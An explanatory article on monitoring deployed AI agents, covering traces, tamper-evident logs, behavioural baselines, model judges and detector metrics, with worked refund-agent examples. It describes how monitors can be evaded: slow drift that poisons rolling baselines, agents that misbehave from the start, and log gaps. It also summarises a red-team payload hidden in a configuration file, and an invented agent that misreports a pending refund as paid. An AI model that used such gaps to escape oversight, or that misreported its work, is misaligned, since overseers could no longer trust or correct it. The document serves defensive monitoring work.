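# Monitoring deployed AI agents: behavioural baselines, model judges and tamper-evident logs

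## What an agent leaves behind, and how it is monitored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a database, an email account or a command line. Businesses use agents to answer customers, fix software and run computer systems, often with nobody watching each step. Monitoring an agent means noticing when it fails or starts to behave differently, and keeping records good enough to establish later what it did. Conventional software monitoring detects crashes, slow responses and error codes, but an agent can get a task wrong without producing any of them.

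The model only produces text. The harness is the software that sends the model its prompt, executes the tool calls in the model's output and returns the results to it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define the harness as all code that executes between model calls, including the code that shortens a long history or writes to the agent's memory. They describe it as the place where audit evidence is "produced or lost", since the harness usually writes the log. The harness also affects the agent's behaviour. They report that coding harnesses running the same model have differed by a factor of up to 40 in the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used per solved task. Any description of an agent's normal behaviour therefore applies to the model and harness together.

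### One run of a refund agent

Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refunds. The agent has two tools, one to look up an order and one to issue a refund, and the shop requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above $50. A customer writes in about a broken kettle. The agent's attempt at this one task, from the request to the final answer, is a run. The ordered record of the run is its trace:

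| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Request | Customer reports that the kettle in order 8841 arrived broken and wants the money back |
| 14:02:09 | Model reply | Asks for the tool `look_up_order` |
| 14:02:09 | Tool call | `look_up_order`, order = 8841 |
| 14:02:10 | Tool result | Success; paid $64.00, delivered three days ago |
| 14:02:12 | Model reply | Asks for the tool `issue_refund` |
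| 14:02:12 | Tool call | `issue_refund`, order = 8841, amount = 64.00 |
| 14:02:13 | Tool result | Success; status = `pending_approval` |
| 14:02:15 | Final answer | Apologises and states that $64.00 is on its way to the customer's card |

Both tools worked, and the customer received a courteous message. The payment system accepted the request and queued it for a supervisor, but no supervisor ever opened the queue, so the customer has not received the money.

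*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates the trace from the outcome for this reason. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Ordinary monitoring covers neither. Imoh (2026) points out in *What Is AI Observability?* that an AI feature can give wrong answers while every service it depends on returns success, and the dashboards stay green because the requests completed. In the kettle example, the dashboards would show an eight-second run and no errors.

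The trace above is better than many real ones because it contains each call's arguments and each result's content. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a log that records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data. Such a log covers the action, but nobody can reconstruct the action from it. If the shop's log had the same gap, an auditor would know that `issue_refund` ran for one second but not whether it refunded $64 or $6,400.

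Missing fields also limit which rules anyone can check. Nian and colleagues classify a run as complying with a rule, violating it, or undecidable from the record. If the log omits approvals, compliance with the shop's $50 limit is always undecidable, however many other events the log contains. Logs often omit approvals and retries. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewrites the email, and a human approves the second version. If the trace contains only the successful send, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent evaded the policy.

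Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which researchers ran existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so when a rule depended on earlier events in a run, the checker could only flag risky types of action. Ordinary traces also omit what the harness does to the agent's working text. When a conversation grows long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite one set of tests in which these summaries kept an average of 17% of the constraints users had set. If the kettle's owner had asked early on for the money to go to a different card, a summary could have dropped the request, and the trace would show the wrong payment but not its cause.

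A trace also does not contain the agent's own history. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The investigators need to know which model version was live that day, which prompt template it used and who approved the release. In many organisations, they write, that information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

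### Where the trace comes from

Software can capture a trace at the harness, at a gateway that tool and model traffic passes through, or at the company that serves the model.

Capture at the harness gives the most detail. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the harness of its coding agent Claude Code, describes a timed record of every model request and tool call, with a separate record of time spent waiting for a human's permission. If one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's records nest inside the first's. By default, the harness exports nothing. When the operator switches the export on, it contains durations, model names and tool names but none of the text that the agent reads or writes. With those settings, the export of the kettle run would omit both the amount and the `pending_approval` status.

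The export can also fail unnoticed. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the software discards the records, with no error in the operator's application unless the operator has turned on diagnostics. The software sends traces in batches, every five seconds by default, and if the process is killed, the unsent batch is lost. If such a trace shows no refund call, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't make one.

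A gateway is a server through which an organisation routes its agents' calls to models and tools. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, says a gateway can record which model the agent requested, which model responded, how long each call took and whether it failed. It does not record planning and tool work inside the harness, or any call that bypasses the gateway. A gateway in front of the shop's payment system could record the refund request and its status even if the harness recorded nothing.

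The model provider receives every prompt and produces every reply, so it can record them too. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta in October 2026. When a customer runs its own harness, however, the provider sees the result of a tool call only in the text that the harness puts into the next prompt. Vendors that host the whole agent can offer more. For example, Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a single file with every turn, model call, action and score of a session.

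The best evidence in a dispute about the kettle may be the card processor's own ledger, which is outside all of these. That ledger is an independent record, meaning that something other than the agent and its harness writes and controls it. A gateway's records can also be independent, provided the harness cannot alter them.

Traces from different layers and vendors are easier to combine if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for monitoring data, is defining shared names for generative AI. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the kettle run would be one `invoke_agent` span with two `execute_tool` spans inside it. Three more spans would cover the model calls, since *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* applies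 both to calls that generate a response and to calls that request a tool. Recording the text of prompts and messages is also opt-in here, because it often contains personal or business data.

These conventions are still a draft. OpenTelemetry labels them "Development", and Wang reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. They were still unstable in October, when Fngi (2026) warned in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* that if a software update renames a field, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without any error. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that fitting the conventions to each agent framework takes "substantial engineering time", and describes a trial in which a team of agents does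 much of the work and engineers review it.

### Baseline, judge and log

An operator can use traces to build a behavioural baseline, a description of what the agent normally does. It may be as simple as the usual number of tool calls, their usual order and the usual length of a run. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) illustrate one in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*. They had a language model label the steps by type in 100 public traces from each of three agents. Two of the agents, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, repair software, but their behaviour differed. Carrying out actions made up 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labelled behaviour and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning made up 15.7% and 24.0% respectively. The samples contained different problems, which may explain some of the gap, but an operator would still be unwise to borrow a baseline from another agent that does similar work.

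A baseline has to allow for chance, because the same agent given the same task twice may take different routes and succeed only once. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. One failed refund therefore doesn't show that an agent has changed. Drift is a change in behaviour over time that exceeds this ordinary variation, and detecting it takes many runs.

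The kettle run would pass a simple baseline check like this, because the agent called the usual two tools in the usual order and finished in the usual time. The error is in what two entries mean: one records the refund as pending, and the other is a message that treats it as paid. To find such mismatches, developers can use a judge, a second language model instructed to score or classify the run. The judge might be given the trace and asked whether the final answer agrees with what the tools returned.

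A few lines of code could make the same check by looking for the refund in the payment ledger. Anthropic advises using code wherever it suffices, since it is cheap to run and gives the same result each time. But somebody must write a check for each condition, and code handles unforeseen valid answers badly. A model judge can assess an apology or an explanation of the returns policy, but its scores can vary from one reading to the next, and Anthropic recommends calibrating it closely against human experts.

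The two methods can support each other. Counting takes little enough compute to use on every run, so an operator can send the judge the unusual runs plus a random sample of the ordinary ones. The sample is essential because the kettle run would otherwise never reach the judge. The judge's verdicts can also help sort past runs into good and bad before anyone builds a baseline from them. The log then holds the traces, the baseline's alarms and the judge's scores. OpenTelemetry's draft already has a standard event for an evaluator's score, label and explanation, Wang notes, so a verdict can be stored with the run it concerns.

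If the log is to serve as proof later, to an auditor or under record-keeping law, the reader needs some assurance that nobody has rewritten it. The log can be immutable, meaning that nobody can change it, or tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected. Suppose a shop employee opens the log after the customer complains and tries to replace `pending_approval` with `approved`. An immutable log blocks the edit, while a tamper-evident log allows it but lets a later check expose it, for example because each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before. Tamper evidence is therefore the weaker guarantee, and it is useful only if somebody carries out the check. The two terms are often confused. Ojewale and colleagues, for example, list "immutability" as a property of audit trails but define it as being "tamper evident or read only", which treats the two as one property.

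Nian and colleagues grade logs on a four-level scale: no protection, append-only storage, entries chained by fingerprints, and digital signatures that an outsider can verify. Only two of the existing approaches they surveyed offered a tamper-evident or cryptographically protected record. Every level above the first concerns whether entries have stayed as they were written (integrity), not whether everything that happened was entered (completeness). If the harness drops the refund call before it reaches the log, the remaining entries can still form an unbroken chain and pass every check.

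### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before release, a developer can design tests with a known right result. Anthropic's guide outlines one for a refund agent much like the shop's. The agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100, send a confirmation and finish within ten turns. A program then checks that the database lists the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, and the kettle run would fail this check. A judge scores empathy and clarity separately.

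After release, customers write the tasks, and nobody has defined the correct end state for each one. Monitoring shows how the agent behaves with real users and finds problems that invented tests miss. But it catches failures only after they have reached somebody, and Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among its drawbacks. Operators can partly make up for this by continuing to run a fixed set of test tasks after launch. Because the tasks stay the same, a falling score suggests that the agent has changed rather than its customers.

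A known answer does not guarantee a fair test, either. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. One of the company's researchers found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% with the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness.

### Measuring a detector

A detector is anything that flags runs as suspicious, whether it compares them with a baseline, asks a judge or applies a fixed rule. To measure one, somebody first has to establish by other means which runs were really bad. Suppose staff at the shop review 100 runs by hand, find 10 bad ones and compare their findings with the detector's flags:

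| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of good runs that it does not flag, 81 of 90, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad, 8 of 17, or 47%, so slightly more than half of this shop's flags are false alarms.

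Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. If the agent improves until only 10 runs in 1,000 are bad, the detector, with unchanged sensitivity and specificity, will flag 8 bad runs and 99 good ones, and its precision will fall to about 7%.

Many detectors give each run a score and let the operator choose the cut-off above which a run is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more bad runs but also raises more false alarms. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad runs from good ones without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The shop's 10 bad and 90 good runs make 900 such pairs, and if the bad run scores higher in 810 of them, with no ties, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC does not depend on how rare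 failures are, so when they are rare, most of the runs flagged by a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 can still be false alarms.

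## Baselines built from tool calls: TraceAegis and the Agent Stability Index

Tool calls are the easiest part of a trace to turn into a baseline. A program can count them and compare their order and arguments without interpreting prose, and a gateway can record them even when the operator has no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. TraceAegis, a research system from October 2025, uses such a baseline to check each new run individually. The Agent Stability Index, from January 2026, compares an agent's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour.

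Security teams monitored people and devices this way long before they monitored agents. Products for user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) learn, for example, when an employee usually logs in and which servers a machine usually contacts, and raise an alarm when that changes. An early system called NIDES kept a short-term and a long-term profile of each user and compared current activity with both, according to slides from SRI, a research institute. Two weaknesses listed in the slides also apply to agents: someone who has always abused their access looks normal, and an intruder can move slowly towards a new norm.

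### How TraceAegis learns what is normal

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates its system on an agent that directs patients to the right department of a clinic. One tool lists the symptom keywords that the clinic recognises, and another recommends departments for a set of keywords. Each of 18 departments also has a tool that returns a checklist for the visit. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent fetches the keywords, asks for a recommendation, and fetches the checklists for orthopaedics and psychiatry. The agent can fetch the two checklists in either order, but it should fetch the keywords first.

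TraceAegis infers these constraints from past normal runs by assigning each tool a level. A tool's level starts as the earliest position it has occupied in any run. The keyword tool gets level 1 and the recommendation tool level 2. Orthopaedics and psychiatry have each come third in some run, so both get level 3. The algorithm then repeatedly rereads the runs, lowering levels wherever a run contains an order that the current levels forbid, until no level changes. Tools that end at the same level count as interchangeable.

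TraceAegis uses the levels to cut each run into short units. The ankle patient's run becomes two units, one going from keywords to recommendation to orthopaedics and the other from keywords to recommendation to psychiatry. The run of a patient who needs five departments becomes five familiar units instead of one long sequence that may never have occurred before.

A language model then reads the inputs and outputs of the calls in each unit and writes a rule for that unit. One unit might yield "knee pain leads to orthopaedics" and another "arm pain leads to orthopaedics". The model merges rules for the same sequence of tools, here into one rule that covers both symptoms, and is instructed to discard outliers.

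TraceAegis splits each new run into units in the same way and checks order first. It flags the run if any unit has never appeared in the past runs, for instance because the agent fetched an orthopaedic checklist before the keywords. Otherwise, a language model compares the details with the rules. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the order check but fails this one. The comparison is deliberately tolerant. Two sets of conditions match if they share one similar item, and an empty condition matches anything, so gaps in the log make a run more likely to pass.

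Because TraceAegis sees only tool calls and their results, it would miss the error in the kettle run, which was in the final message.

### Test results

Liu and colleagues tested the clinic agent and a second agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They collected 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half the abnormal runs contained sequences that never occur in normal work, such as a search for sensitive files. The other half followed a familiar order but broke the logic between steps, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

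The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, where 1.0 is perfect. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis scored 0.96 on the clinic and 0.93 on procurement. (The paper's introduction swaps these two figures.) When DeepSeek-V3 judged the same runs without TraceAegis, it scored 0.85 on the clinic and 0.84 on procurement.

On procurement, the order check was the more dependable of the two. TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models tested. Of the 150 runs with a familiar order but faulty logic, it caught 64 with the weakest model and 130 with the best.

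The levels also contributed more than the rules did. When the researchers removed the levels and kept DeepSeek-V3, F1 on the clinic fell to 0.76, compared with 0.91 when they removed the rules. Without levels, the model had to derive rules from whole runs. In one case it merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a muddled rule that left out the oncology visit.

About half the runs in the test were abnormal, a far higher share than in normal operation. The published precision and accuracy fit a test set with about 300 normal runs per scenario, of which TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 for the clinic and 21 for procurement. If 10 of every 1,000 clinic runs were abnormal, TraceAegis would, at the same error rates, catch nearly all of them but also flag about 33 normal runs, so its precision would be around 23%.

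Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis in a red-team exercise at a technology company, where staff attacked one of the company's own agents in an authorised sandbox. The agent looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages, the last two being runtime verification and the final report. The attackers hid a payload in a configuration file that the agent would fetch, which made the agent write the report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences, a sensitivity of 94.3%, and separately identified 14 malicious instructions among 1,087 tool responses. The researchers do not say how many false alarms it raised in the exercise, so its precision is unknown.

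### Open-ended work

All three agents follow a more or less fixed workflow. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) distinguishes such agents, where program code decides the next step, from those where the language model does. It places most existing applications in the fixed group, so TraceAegis may suit many of them. But someone using TraceAegis has to collect normal runs for every workflow. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) lists the need for labelled templates for each scenario as the method's main drawback.

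TraceAegis has raised many false alarms on more varied work. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that it wrongly intervened in 34% to 36% of 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of travel, office, banking and messaging tasks. The rate depended on which model ran the agent. *AgentSentry* presents a rival defence, so its researchers had no incentive to tune TraceAegis well. Their explanation is still plausible. Legitimate work contains rare branches and optional tool calls, and different models plan differently, so an unfamiliar sequence is often harmless.

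Another difficulty is that Liu and colleagues assume new data can add to what TraceAegis has learned but "cannot invalidate previously discovered relationships". This assumption is reasonable only while the workflow stays the same. Suppose the clinic adds a consent form that the agent must complete before it recommends a department. The old units without the consent form remain in the baseline, so a run that skips the form still passes the order check.

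The published algorithm does not satisfy the assumption either, because it can only lower levels. Suppose the clinic's normal data includes one faulty run in which the agent fetched the orthopaedic checklist first, then the keywords, then the recommendation. The checklist drops to level 1. In ordinary runs the keywords and the recommendation come before the checklist, so the algorithm lowers both of them to level 1 too. All three tools now count as interchangeable and each becomes its own unit, so the order check accepts them in any sequence. More correct runs would not restore the rule, so the operator would have to find the faulty run, remove it and rebuild the levels.

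For open-ended agents, this can happen even when nothing is wrong. A coding agent typically reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and then reads the file again. Once a run returns to its first tool, the algorithm puts every tool used before the return on level 1, so the order check can't enforce any order among them. Such an agent may need a baseline of frequencies instead of fixed sequences.

Any baseline of tool calls also depends on how much each call shows about what the agent did. If a coding agent runs a helper script, the trace may contain one command-line call and nothing about the files the script changed. *AgentSpy* (2026) addresses this by recording system activity from outside the agent's process and using those records to compare repeated runs.

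### Comparing one period with another

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together over hundreds of interactions. It combines twelve measures in four groups:

| Group and weight | Measure | How Rath computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency, 0.30 | Meaning of outputs | Cosine similarity of text embeddings for equivalent inputs |
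| | Reasoning path | Edit distance between reasoning chains, divided by length |
| | Confidence | Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and actual accuracy |
| Tool use, 0.25 | Choice of tools | Chi-squared statistic on tool frequencies |
| | Order of tools | Levenshtein (edit) distance between sequences |
| | Tool parameters | KL divergence between distributions of values |
| Coordination between agents, 0.25 | Agreement | Share of decisions with unanimity or a large majority |
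| | Handoffs | Average number of messages needed to delegate a task |
| | Roles | Mutual information between agents and types of task |
| Behavioural boundaries, 0.20 | Output length | Coefficient of variation of token counts |
| | Errors | Clustering of error types, to find new ones |
| | Human intervention | Share of interactions that a person has to override or correct |

Each measure is rescaled so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none. The index averages the three measures in each group and then weights the groups:

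ASI = 0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries

The first 20 interactions are the baseline. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and counts drift as detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The tool-call measures separate which actions an agent takes from the order in which it takes them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction with a refund agent that sometimes completes every type of action the job requires and sometimes only issues the refund. Its choice of actions varies, even if it always performs them in the same order.

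To see how the chi-squared measure works, suppose the online shop gives its refund agent a third tool, `ask_supervisor`, and counts 100 calls in each of two periods. These numbers are invented:

| Tool | Baseline period | Recent period | Expected in each if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| `issue_refund` | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| `ask_supervisor` | 20 | 10 | 15 |

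The statistic is the sum of (O − E)² / E over all six cells, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. Look-ups contribute nothing, each refund cell contributes 25/35, and each supervisor cell contributes 25/15, for a total of 4.76. With three tools and two periods, the usual 5% threshold is 5.99, so the test does not flag the change, even though the agent now consults a supervisor half as often. Differences this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

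If the shop had counted 200 calls per period with the same proportions, the statistic would double to 9.52, well above the threshold. A busy agent therefore looks less stable than a less active one whose mix of calls changed by the same amount. A standard remedy is Cramér's V, which here divides the statistic by the total number of calls across both periods and takes the square root, giving 0.15 for either number of calls. The test also assumes that calls are independent, but a refund usually follows a look-up, so an operator should compare whole runs or treat the probabilities as rough.

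Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. A program computes it by filling in a table of distances between the first i steps of one run and the first j steps of the other:

d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if the two steps use the same tool and 1 if they don't. The distance between "look up, refund" and "look up, look up, ask supervisor, refund" is 2, because the longer run has two extra calls.

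KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares how often each parameter value occurs recently, P(x), with how often it occurred in the baseline, Q(x):

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose 10% of refunds were above $50 in the baseline and 30% are now. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. A value that never occurred in the baseline, such as a new currency, would make the divergence infinite unless the operator had assigned unseen values a small probability in advance.

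Neither chi-squared nor KL divergence has a fixed upper limit, and Rath gives no formula for converting them to the 0-to-1 scale the index requires. Two operators could therefore apply the index to the same traces and get different scores.

Averaging also hides concentrated changes. If all three tool measures fell to zero while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75. The alarm goes off only below 0.75, so an agent could replace its entire pattern of tool use without triggering it. Operators would do better to watch the twelve measures separately. An operator with a single agent would also have to drop the coordination group from the index and decide how to redistribute its weight.

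### Evidence for the index

All of Rath's results come from simulations of 847 workflows in enterprise automation, financial analysis and compliance, using what Rath calls the behavioural characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models. The method section describes only simulated deployments, although Rath writes in the limitations that the data "derives from enterprise applications in financial services", which might suggest real ones.

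In the simulation, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones. These numbers follow from how Rath modelled drift, so they are not evidence that deployed agents lose this much reliability.

Rath did not validate the weights either. The paper does not fit them to labelled failures, compare them with alternatives, or test whether the 0.75 threshold separates good periods from bad. Part of the evidence linking a low index to harm is also circular. Human interventions were about three times as frequent in systems with a low index, but frequent intervention itself lowers the index because it is one of the twelve measures. By contrast, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) sets its threshold by first measuring how much repeated runs of an unchanged agent differ. The Agent Stability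 Index is best treated as a checklist of things to measure.

### A proposal for exchanging baselines

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, April 2026) proposes a common format for agent baselines, explicitly modelled on UEBA. A baseline would cover the rate and mix of an agent's events, the number of different tools it uses, its cost per task and how concentrated its payments are among recipients. Organisations could sign baselines and share them with each other, so that an agent's history is available wherever it is deployed. Monitors could also compare an agent with others that do similar work.

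In Sharif's worked example, a shopping agent makes 95% of its payments through Stripe, usually for around $40, and produces about eight events a minute. A malicious prompt then makes it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in 30 seconds, to a new recipient and by a different payment method. Almost any baseline would catch that, and the proposal includes no measurements of its performance on less obvious cases.

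AEBA is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The IETF's status page for the April version lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream, so it is not an IETF standard. Sharif submitted a revision in August 2026, which expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. An organisation that receives a baseline from another can rely on it only if both run the same model and harness.

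### Rebuilding a baseline

A baseline goes out of date when the operator changes the model, harness, prompt, tools or policies. The old baseline may then flag nearly every run. But if the operator builds a new one from the agent's next runs without checking them, any fault the change introduced becomes part of the new baseline.

Running the same requests through the old and new versions before updating helps to avoid this. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. If 14 of 200 requests had different types of outcome, the drift would be 7%, and somebody would read those 14 cases before accepting the update. The drift figure is not a failure rate, because some changes may be improvements. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but one answer is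 wrong, so *RADE* pairs it with correctness checks.

Some changes happen without notice. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write a database function on two consecutive days. The code passed every test on the first day and failed one for safe encoding on the second. The researchers suspected a silent change in the provider's infrastructure, although a single failure could also be chance. AEBA would require a signed record of every deployment, so that a monitor could treat a sudden shift without one as suspicious. This works for changes the operator makes, but a provider's unannounced change would still look like an unexplained shift that somebody would have to investigate.

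*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) discusses keeping a frozen copy of the approved system, including its starting memory, and periodically replaying a sample of live inputs through it. Comparing the copy with the deployed agent can reveal changes caused by accumulated memory, even when nobody has updated the software. A shop would have to connect the copy to a dummy payment system so that it didn't issue refunds a second time.

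### Learning bad behaviour as normal

Many monitors update their baselines continuously to keep up with legitimate change, which makes slow contamination possible. If someone coaxed the refund agent into paying 1% more each day, a baseline covering the previous 24 hours would only ever show a tiny difference, but after 90 days the refunds would be almost two and a half times their original size.

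Sharif's August draft requires a long-term baseline alongside the short one and recommends 90 days for it. On day 90, the average refund would be about 50% above the average of the previous 90 days, which is easy to notice. If refunds grew by only 0.1% a day, however, the gap would be less than 5%. With a longer window, an attacker has to raise refunds more slowly but can still avoid notice. A fixed baseline doesn't change as the attacker raises refunds, but it also falls behind legitimate changes such as higher prices.

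Experiments outside language models support the same conclusion. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually distorted the observations of simulated control systems and tested three families of detector. When the distortion grew more slowly than a certain rate, the detectors classed it as normal variation. None detected a distortion that rose and fell in a regular wave.

Operators can also test a new baseline before adopting it. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor that compares users' prompts, rather than tool calls, with examples of good and bad behaviour. When feedback yields new examples, the monitor accepts them only if they raise AUROC on a labelled test set by more than 0.005. The same check would suit tool-call baselines, provided the test set contains the kinds of misbehaviour that matter and stays separate from the data used for updates. Admitting only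 successful runs to the baseline is a weaker safeguard, because an agent can reach the right result through unauthorised actions.

None of these methods helps if the agent has behaved badly from the start. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA cannot detect an agent that is malicious but always stays within its baseline. If the refund agent has ignored the $50 approval limit since its first day, ignoring it is part of the baseline. SRI's slides list fixed prohibitions among the remedies for this weakness in user profiles. The shop could add one by having the payment system refuse any refund above $50 without a recorded approval.

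## A baseline built only from successful runs: SILENT-Bench

An operator can often confirm later that a run succeeded, for example when a refund reaches the customer's card. Failures take more work to collect because somebody has to notice and label each one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a monitor that needs no labelled failures. They built a baseline from successful runs alone and measured how well a run's distance from it reveals silent failures, which are runs that end normally even though the agent missed its goal.

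### The test runs

The SILENT-Bench corpus uses the tasks from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent has tools for reading and changing the company's records, and one for transferring the customer to a human. After each run, a program compares the final state of the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced.

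The main corpus contains 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with another open model playing the customer. Only 64 of them succeeded. An earlier corpus contains 165 runs, 21 of them successful, with GPT-4o playing the customer. In most failures the agent simply stopped. In one airline task, a larger Llama model looked up the customer's details and transferred the customer to a human without making the requested change to the reservation. No tool returned an error, and the model's messages were fluent and courteous.

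Llama's 64 successes may include runs in which the agent gave up on a task that needed no action. Some tasks require no change to the database, such as a refund request that the agent should decline because the ticket is non-refundable, so an agent that does nothing passes them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, and *Veritas* (2026) describes the same flaw in 24 airline tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. Llama did worse than the do-nothing agent in both domains, succeeding in 46 of 200 airline runs (23%) and 18 of 460 retail runs (4%).

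### How the detector scores a run

As a language model processes its input, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The detector reads the last layer's activations just before the agent takes each step, which gives 4,096 numbers per step for Llama-3.1-8B.

To build the baseline, the detector takes every step of the trusted runs (the successful ones) and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation. It then measures how far each step of a new run lies from those means:

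z = √( average of ((h − μ) / σ)² over all activations )

Here h is the activation's value at that step. A typical step in a trusted run has a z of about 1. Naagarajan and Streif use the largest z among a run's steps as its activation score, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step.

The detector can also use tool errors and text distance as signals. The first is whether any tool returned an error. For the second, a small language model converts the agent's messages into a vector (an embedding), and the detector measures how far the vector's direction is from the average for trusted runs. The detector expresses each signal in standard deviations from the trusted mean and adds the signals with equal weight. It flags a run if the total is above the 90% quantile of the trusted runs' totals, which means about 10% of good runs trigger false alarms. The operator can choose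 a different false-alarm rate without having seen any failures.

For a small example with invented numbers, suppose the online shop runs its refund agent on a model with only two activations. In trusted runs, the first has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. In a new run, the agent looks up an order, writes to the customer and then transfers the case to a human without issuing the refund:

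| Step | Activations | Standard deviations from the mean | Distance z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 and 5.0 | 1 and 0 | √(1/2) = 0.71 |
| Write to the customer | 1.5 and 6.0 | −1 and 1 | √(2/2) = 1.00 |
| Transfer to a human | 3.5 and 9.0 | 3 and 4 | √(25/2) = 3.54 |

The run's activation score is 3.54. If trusted runs have an average score of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, this run is 3.4 standard deviations above average. If a fifth of trusted runs contain a tool error, that signal has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. This run contains no tool error, so it gets −0.5. Its text distance is one standard deviation above the trusted mean, which adds 1.0, for a total of 3.9. If 18 of the shop's 20 trusted runs have totals of 2.3 or less, the threshold is 2.3 and the detector flags the run.

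### Results

On the main corpus, Naagarajan and Streif measured each signal separately:

| Signal | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 |
| Tool sequences unseen in trusted runs | 0.619 | 0.565–0.670 |
| Text distance | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 |
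| Model judge (Mistral-24B) | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 |

Activations did best, but counting steps came second, and it requires no access to the model and almost no computing. The researchers' main tests compare activations with transcript length and with text distance, and both differences are far too large to be due to chance. Activations beat step count by only 0.071, and the intervals overlap. Nearly all of that lead comes from the retail runs, where activations scored 0.794 and step count scored 0.585. On airline runs, the scores were 0.783 and 0.769. Only 18 retail runs succeeded, so the evidence for the retail gap is weak.

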